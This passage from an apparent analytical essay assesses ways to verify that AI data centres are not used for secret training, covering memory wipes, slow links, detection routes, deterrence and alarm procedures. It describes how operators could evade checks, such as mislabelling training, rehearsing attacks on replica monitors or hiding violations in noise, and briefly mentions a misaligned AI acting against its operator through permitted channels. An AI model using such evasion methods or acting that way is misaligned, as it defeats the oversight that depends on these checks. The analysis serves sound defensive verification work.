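| 48 hours | 1.5 percent | 173 GB | 21.6 GB |

The weights of the 100-billion-parameter model take up 200 GB, which is too much for any row, but the operator could compress them. Scher and Thiergart cite preliminary work suggesting that about one bit per parameter may be enough if the model can then retrain to recover its quality. The compressed weights would take up 12.5 GB, which takes three and a half hours to return at 1 MB/s and 28 hours at 125 KB/s. A daily wipe would therefore stop this model only at the 125 KB/s limit. The compression that helps DiLoCo is less useful here because it shrinks each update, and a wiped group has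 to recover the sum of all of them.

Small models are harder to stop because they can be copied back soon after a memory wipe. At 1 MB/s, a 3 GB model takes 50 minutes. This is why *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* calls for a wipe every few minutes, which is impossible if each wipe takes 43 minutes. The essay also suggests that verifiers would have to erase more than 99.99 percent of a rack's memory and probably could not do so within a year, partly because firmware hides some memory. Amodo Design is more optimistic and expects to leave less than one gibibyte unerased, but it has yet to work out how to wipe the hall's network switches.

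Wipes would also make it harder to run an unapproved model. Bandwidth limits alone hardly affect this, because once the model is in a group, its answers are ordinary text and fit through the slow link as easily as an approved model's. If the verifier checks every model that enters over the fast connection, the operator has to bring the unapproved one in over the slow link and start again after each wipe. Neither measure prevents customers from misusing an approved model or stops it from being used to produce training data for a hidden site.

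### Chips that can only run models

A more permanent solution would be a chip that can run finished models but not train them. Such a chip could, for example, store its weights in memory that nobody can rewrite. The seal would then be enough to maintain the restriction, because the operator would have to bring in other chips to train anything.

Such chips would not be available soon. Scher and Thiergart say researchers must start work on them early, but give no date. Designing and mass-producing a new chip usually takes years, and the operator would then have to replace the chips it already owns. At the 2025 price of an H100, replacing 10,000 chips would cost about $310 million. A chip with fixed weights would also be useless once its model was out of date, while one that could load new weights could run an unapproved model.

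### What legitimate users would lose

Companies that only serve text would lose the least, but they would still have to change their systems. Streaming services add formatting to each token. If half of the sample entry's tokens were answers, that formatting alone would come to about 13 MB/s per group, so the operator would have to add it outside the group.

AI agents would need bigger changes. In Lucid Computing's design, web searches and code run outside the racks, and each result comes back as a new request. Because routing is random, the next request in a conversation may go to a different rack, so the user's software has to resend the whole conversation. Engineers could no longer freely install software or debug programs inside a rack.

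Images and video are a bigger problem. In Sarbakysh and Moskvin's test, one image every two seconds came close to the 1 MB/s limit, and a group of 128 chips could produce far more. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting most groups to text and watching the others more closely. They also consider letting images in but only text out. That would suit customers who want a model to look at pictures, but a faster incoming link would also let someone reload a secret model sooner after a wipe.

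Researchers would lose the most, because large scientific simulations and permitted training runs both need fast links between groups. The restrictions therefore suit an inference-only rule much better than a cap on the size of training runs. Under a cap, the operator could legitimately ask to have its fast cables restored.

Scher and Thiergart see this reversibility as both an advantage and a weakness. States may accept slow links more readily because they can restore the fast ones if the rules change, but a state that left the agreement could restore them just as easily.

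## Combining the measures and judging whether they are enough

Every measure a verifier could add to a sealed hall has gaps. Reruns can expose a false log entry but not a missing one, and slow cables still let one group of chips train a small model by itself. A verifier will therefore need several measures and some way to judge whether the combination is good enough.

### Finding the weakest route

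An assessor could proceed like this:

1. State the rule, including the size of violation that matters and the period in which it could happen.
2. List every route by which an operator could break the rule.
3. For each route, name the measure that would detect the violation and estimate its chance of doing so.
4. Judge the scheme by the route with the lowest chance of detection, because a sensible cheat will choose that one.

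The four claims that Baker and colleagues adapted from the IAEA are a good start for the list in step 2, but they are too broad to complete it. For example, an operator could leave an undeclared run on known chips out of the log or hide it by logging real work as needing more chips than it did, and these two methods call for different measures.

Suppose the example hall of 10,000 chips is only allowed to run approved models for customers, and the assessor wants to rule out a training run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP within a year. Such a run would take 7.9 percent of the hall's capacity, or about 790 chips. The ratings below are rough judgements because nobody has tested a complete scheme against a determined operator.

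| Route | Seal only | Seal, declarations and sampled recomputation | The same, plus compute accounting and either attestation or restricted hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bring in extra chips | Good | Good | Good |
| Log the training as customer service | None | Good: 37 random checks find it 95 percent of the time | Good |
| Overstate the chip time that real work needed | None | Poor: every rerun matches | Fair, if the verifier can estimate the time accurately |
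| Leave the run out of the log and keep the results inside | None | Poor: the operator can say the chips were idle | Fair with restricted hardware, good with attestation if the verifier trusts the chips |
| Defeat the verifier's own equipment | Fair | Fair | Fair, but poor for attestation if the manufacturer helps the operator |
| Have approved models write training data for a hidden site | None | Poor | Poor |
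| Train on chips that nobody registered | None | None | None |

If the facility is only sealed, the operator has several ways to train secretly without risk of being caught. The second package blocks one of them very well, but a cheating operator would use another, so increasing the reruns from 37 to 3,700 would hardly improve the scheme. The third package is the first with a reasonable chance of detecting every kind of secret training inside the hall. Its main weakness is hidden chips outside the hall, which more equipment inside would do little to address.

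Adding a measure can also add a route. Attestation, for instance, introduces signing keys worth stealing. The assessor should therefore go through the list again after each change.

Some measures strengthen each other. With compute accounting alone, the verifier has to explain all but 7.9 percent of the hall's work. If the verifier also splits the hall into groups with slow connections between them, training across groups becomes less efficient. At 40 percent efficiency, which is a guess for the 16 or so groups involved, the operator would need 2.5 times as much computation to get an equally good model. The verifier could then leave almost 20 percent of the work unexplained before such a model became possible. The operator would still break a rule based on FLOP, but would gain much less by it.

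Two measures on the same route help most if they fail for different reasons. If one catches an unlogged run 70 percent of the time, the other catches it 60 percent of the time, and they fail independently, at least one catches it 1 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 88 percent of the time. If both depend on the same firmware, a single flaw could disable both. Baker and colleagues therefore propose six largely independent layers: security features in the chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews, and national intelligence. They think each layer, fully developed, could verify compliance by itself.

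### Choosing measures according to trust

The right combination of measures also depends on who is checking whom, because that determines which evidence the verifier can trust and how it can respond to a violation.

A domestic regulator has the easiest task. It can demand records, question staff under oath and fine a company that lies. It can probably also trust the chip manufacturer, so it could rely mainly on declarations, an outside auditor and attestation. It may not need a facility seal if the company has little chance of hiding chips from suppliers and tax authorities. This arrangement fails if the government itself wants the prohibited model, so for the international case Cankaya assumes that a state and all its companies are working together to cheat.

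An exporter can't compel a foreign customer to testify, but it can refuse to sell more chips. It also usually trusts the manufacturer, which may be the exporter itself. Attestation and location checks are therefore attractive, along with occasional inspections for tampering, which matter because the customer has the chips in its possession. The customer has to accept being monitored through the seller's hardware. Baker and colleagues suggest that checking how customers use exported chips could replace some of the American bans on sales to whole countries and give American companies more revenue.

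Rival states share neither a court nor a supplier. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report on a May 2026 meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, describes attestations from inside an adversary's data centre as insufficient by themselves and external measurements as probably harder to manipulate in some ways. Rivals would therefore need the seal, taps, reruns on each side's own computers, and probably restricted hardware. Each state would be both operator and verifier, so it would have to accept in its own data centres whatever it demanded in the other's. That should discourage unreasonable demands, but it may also lead both sides to settle for weak checks.

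### Deterring a cheat who has to stay hidden

Must a scheme between rivals catch every violation? Cankaya argues that it need not, using an idea from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell called the covert adversary. An open attacker can try again after each failure. A state that wants to stay in an agreement while secretly breaking it can't, because one failure exposes it. A possible penalty should deter such a state if

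p × C > G

where p is the chance of detection, C the cost of getting caught and G the expected gain from cheating. If getting caught would cost a state ten times what it hopes to gain, any chance above 10 percent is enough. The chance also grows with repetition. A state that cheats every quarter, with a 10 percent risk each time, has a 72 percent chance of being caught within three years.

The argument is sound for violations that must continue for a long time, but it is much weaker if one success is enough. The example hall could complete a run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 29 days, and nobody can take back the knowledge of how to build the model. If a government believes that one model would give it a decisive military advantage, G may exceed C. In that case, the inequality fails even if detection is certain (p = 1).

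Cankaya acknowledges that a state could also rehearse by building a replica of the monitoring system, attacking it in private, and then using only the methods that worked reliably. A real attempt would then be less likely to be detected than public tests suggest. Cankaya replies that the attacker would have to get past every layer at once, on every attempt. A rehearsed attack with a 90 percent chance of evading each of three independent layers would still fail 27 percent of the time, which might deter a cautious government but not a desperate one. The forged records would also have to survive later checks with better software.

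The argument also assumes that a cheater cares about being caught. A state that has decided to leave the agreement can expel the inspectors and start training openly. The verifier would know immediately but might have only weeks to respond. One reader of the LessWrong version of Cankaya's paper raised another exception, a misaligned AI model that acts against its operator's wishes through permitted channels. Its traffic would match the records, and the prospect of a later penalty might not deter it.

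### What to do when an alarm goes off

Deterrence also depends on what happens after detection, because a single alarm is usually weak evidence of cheating. Suppose that the verifier puts the probability of cheating this quarter at 1 percent, and that its system would raise an alarm 90 percent of the time if the operator were cheating and 20 percent of the time if it were not. After an alarm, the probability of cheating is

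0.01 × 0.9 / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.2) ≈ 4 percent

An accusation at this point would probably be wrong. But if a closer look would confirm 95 percent of real violations and only 1 percent of innocent faults, a positive result raises the probability to about 81 percent. The sensible response to an alarm is therefore to collect better evidence, and the operator has to reveal more at each step. For the example hall, the parties might agree on these:

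1. All three sets of computers in the isolated facility repeat the check, in case one of them was faulty.
2. The verifier checks more records from the same chips and the same hours.
3. The operator opens the full logs for those chips inside the facility.
4. Inspectors examine the chips and interview the people who ran them.
5. The operator switches the chips off until the two sides have settled the cause.

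Cankaya wants an agreed procedure of this kind that reliably attributes an alarm to error or malice, but leaves the details to others because they are partly political. Each step would need a deadline of days, or an operator could dispute the first alarm until a 29-day run had finished. If an operator refuses to take part, Baker and colleagues suggest presuming a violation, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation.

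Two readers of Cankaya's paper think that false alarms could undermine deterrence. One of them, who calls attribution the least specified part of the proposal, argued that a cheat doesn't have to avoid the checks if it keeps its violations within the usual level of noise, because the verifier will gradually learn to dismiss them.

How serious this objection is depends on the detector. Suppose the verifier reruns 9,300 records a quarter and expects about one to fail for innocent reasons. If the operator logs a 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP run as customer service over the year, 7.9 percent of the records are false, which would produce more than 700 mismatches. Six or more mismatches in a quarter would happen by chance only about once in 1,700 quarters, so the parties can agree on a number that automatically triggers an investigation. The objection is much stronger for power monitors, which might produce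 over 1,000 false alarms an hour across the hall, and for AI inspectors that judge what a customer was trying to do. Those detectors are better used to decide where to look next.

Overreacting can be just as damaging. Cankaya cites the overconfident assessment of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction to show the danger of escalating on ambiguous technical evidence. A verifier can reduce this danger by running the system for a while before the agreement takes effect, to learn which faults are common and what causes them. Baker and colleagues also suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, so that one government can't shut down a rival's data centres based on its own interpretation of an alarm.

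### How ready the measures are, and what they would cost

Cankaya expects political and commercial acceptance to depend on meeting the cost targets of 10 percent and, ideally, 1 percent of the monitored hardware's price. For the example hall's $310 million of chips, the targets are $31 million and $3.1 million. Nobody has built a whole system whose cost could be compared with them. The lower target looks difficult for a hall of this size. If the isolated facility had three racks with 72 comparable chips each, those chips alone would cost about $6.8 million. At a site with 100,000 chips, they would cost about 0.2 percent as much as the monitored hardware.

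Existing prototypes are much smaller than that. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot that combines network taps with DiFR, the test of whether a text is a plausible output of the declared model, on one rack of H200s. The firm also publishes a status report on the engineering work that verification by recomputation needs. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* summarises its grades. The algorithms have made significant progress, but these workstreams are "not on track":

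- securing the computers that do the reruns
- reporting the results
- making sure that taps are correctly installed
- physical security and audits

No one has started attacking a recomputation system to find its flaws. Even physical security, which is the most familiar component of the scheme and the one a facility seal is supposed to provide, needs more work in this setting.

Lucid Computing hopes to close some of these gaps in 18 months. It is installing several kinds of monitoring on two servers, with 16 H100s in total, inside a government-funded research institute. The institute chooses and runs the attacks without showing Lucid Computing the plan, and the results will be public even if the system fails. That seems a good way to learn what works. But 16 chips are 0.16 percent of the example hall. Lucid Computing says that nobody has solved how to scale from two servers to 100,000 chips,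 and that the result will not be good enough for a treaty.

#### The estimate in Plan A

The best-known timetable is more optimistic. Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026 as part of *AI 2040*, is a proposal for a joint American and Chinese system of regulation. Both countries would trace existing chips through sales records, control the supply of new ones, and move them to data centres that each side could audit. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the monitoring technology would take one to two years to prepare, so it would be ready between mid-2027 and mid-2028. That may be enough time for a first version that checks inference, but it looks too short for the whole third package at sites with 100,000 chips, since a test on 16 chips is expected to take 18 months.

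Plan A also offers a useful standard for judging whether a scheme is accurate enough. It estimates that the two countries could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, leaving 1.5 percent that a cheat might have hidden. If a country owned a million chips like those in the example hall, the hidden share would be 15,000, enough to finish a 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP run in 19 days if they worked together efficiently. So Plan A can't rule out every large secret run. Instead, it argues that the hidden chips would need more than a decade to produce an AI capable of giving their owner a decisive advantage, and that the agreement should achieve its purpose before then.

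By that standard, the unexplained work at monitored sites should be small compared with what the cheat can already do elsewhere. If monitoring leaves 5 percent unexplained, the cheat's total more than quadruples, from 1.5 percent of the country's computing power to about 6.4 percent. With 1 percent unexplained, it rises to about 2.5 percent. Accounting for 95 percent of the work was a sensible goal if a state might hide 5 percent of its chips. If Plan A's estimate is right, verifiers should aim for about 99 percent.

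#### Critics' doubts

One reader of Cankaya's paper doubted that exact reruns were practical for operators. Every library, compiler and custom program would have to behave identically each time, and any update could break this. The reader predicted that the resulting slowdown would drive both honest and dishonest work to unmonitored chips. Cankaya answered that most inference software already gives identical results under fixed conditions, and the reader largely agreed for inference but not for training. Cankaya also recommends starting with inference and auditing finished models until researchers can verify training.

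Another reader pointed out that the approach fails if a government can build data centres that the verifier doesn't know about. Cankaya agreed and considers this more a political problem than a technical one.

A third reader thought Cankaya was asking for too much too soon, and would begin with cheap, coarse monitoring, using measurements cloud companies already collect, and send inspectors wherever the data suggested possible training. This is probably the best place for a domestic regulator to begin. Between rivals, though, the measurements would come from equipment the suspected cheat controls.

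### What laws and agreements require now

As of early December 2026, no law or international agreement appears to require operators to use any of these methods to verify their workloads. The EU's AI Act has a compute threshold, but it relies on developers to report that they have reached it.

Companies have shown some interest. Amodo Design, which builds verification equipment and would benefit from more funding, notes that leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government in July 2026 to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed an accord with the White House, and in December they agreed on deadlines. Each company is to hire an external auditor by 31 December, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By the same date,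 they are to form internal safety teams and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by the end of January.

These commitments are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. They concern model safety, and none of them includes checking what a company's chips compute. An auditor with good access could still ask for the kind of compute log that Dean and Larsen propose. This would be a cheap first step towards the second package, but it would not help to convince China.

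### Switching off what nobody can check

If two states wanted to pause training tomorrow, they could not wait for better tools. They would probably have to shut data centres down, as David (in Somerville) expects. A seal and a power meter are enough to check a shutdown, so this option is available now, but it would also stop all the permitted work.

The choice doesn't have to be all or nothing. The verifier can let some chips run and disconnect the rest, with the number depending on how much of the work it can explain:

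chips that may stay on = FLOP to rule out / (unexplained share × FLOP per chip)

At 40 percent utilisation, each chip in the example hall performs about 1.26 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in a year. To rule out a 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP run within a year, the limits are:

| Share of the work that the verifier can't explain | Chips that may stay on |
|---|---|
| 100 percent (seal only) | about 790 |
| 40 percent | about 2,000 |
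| 20 percent | about 4,000 |
| 7.9 percent or less | all 10,000 |

For the draft treaty's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the first three numbers fall to a tenth of their values, and the last row requires an unexplained share of at most 0.79 percent. A verifier that assumes peak speed at 16-bit precision has to multiply the number of chips by 0.4. Halls that could work together on one run have to share a single limit.

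The formula gives the operator a good reason to cooperate. In a hall with only a seal, about 9,200 chips worth about $290 million would sit idle. If the operator cut the unexplained share from 100 percent to 20 percent by installing taps and keeping better records, it could switch about 3,200 of them back on.
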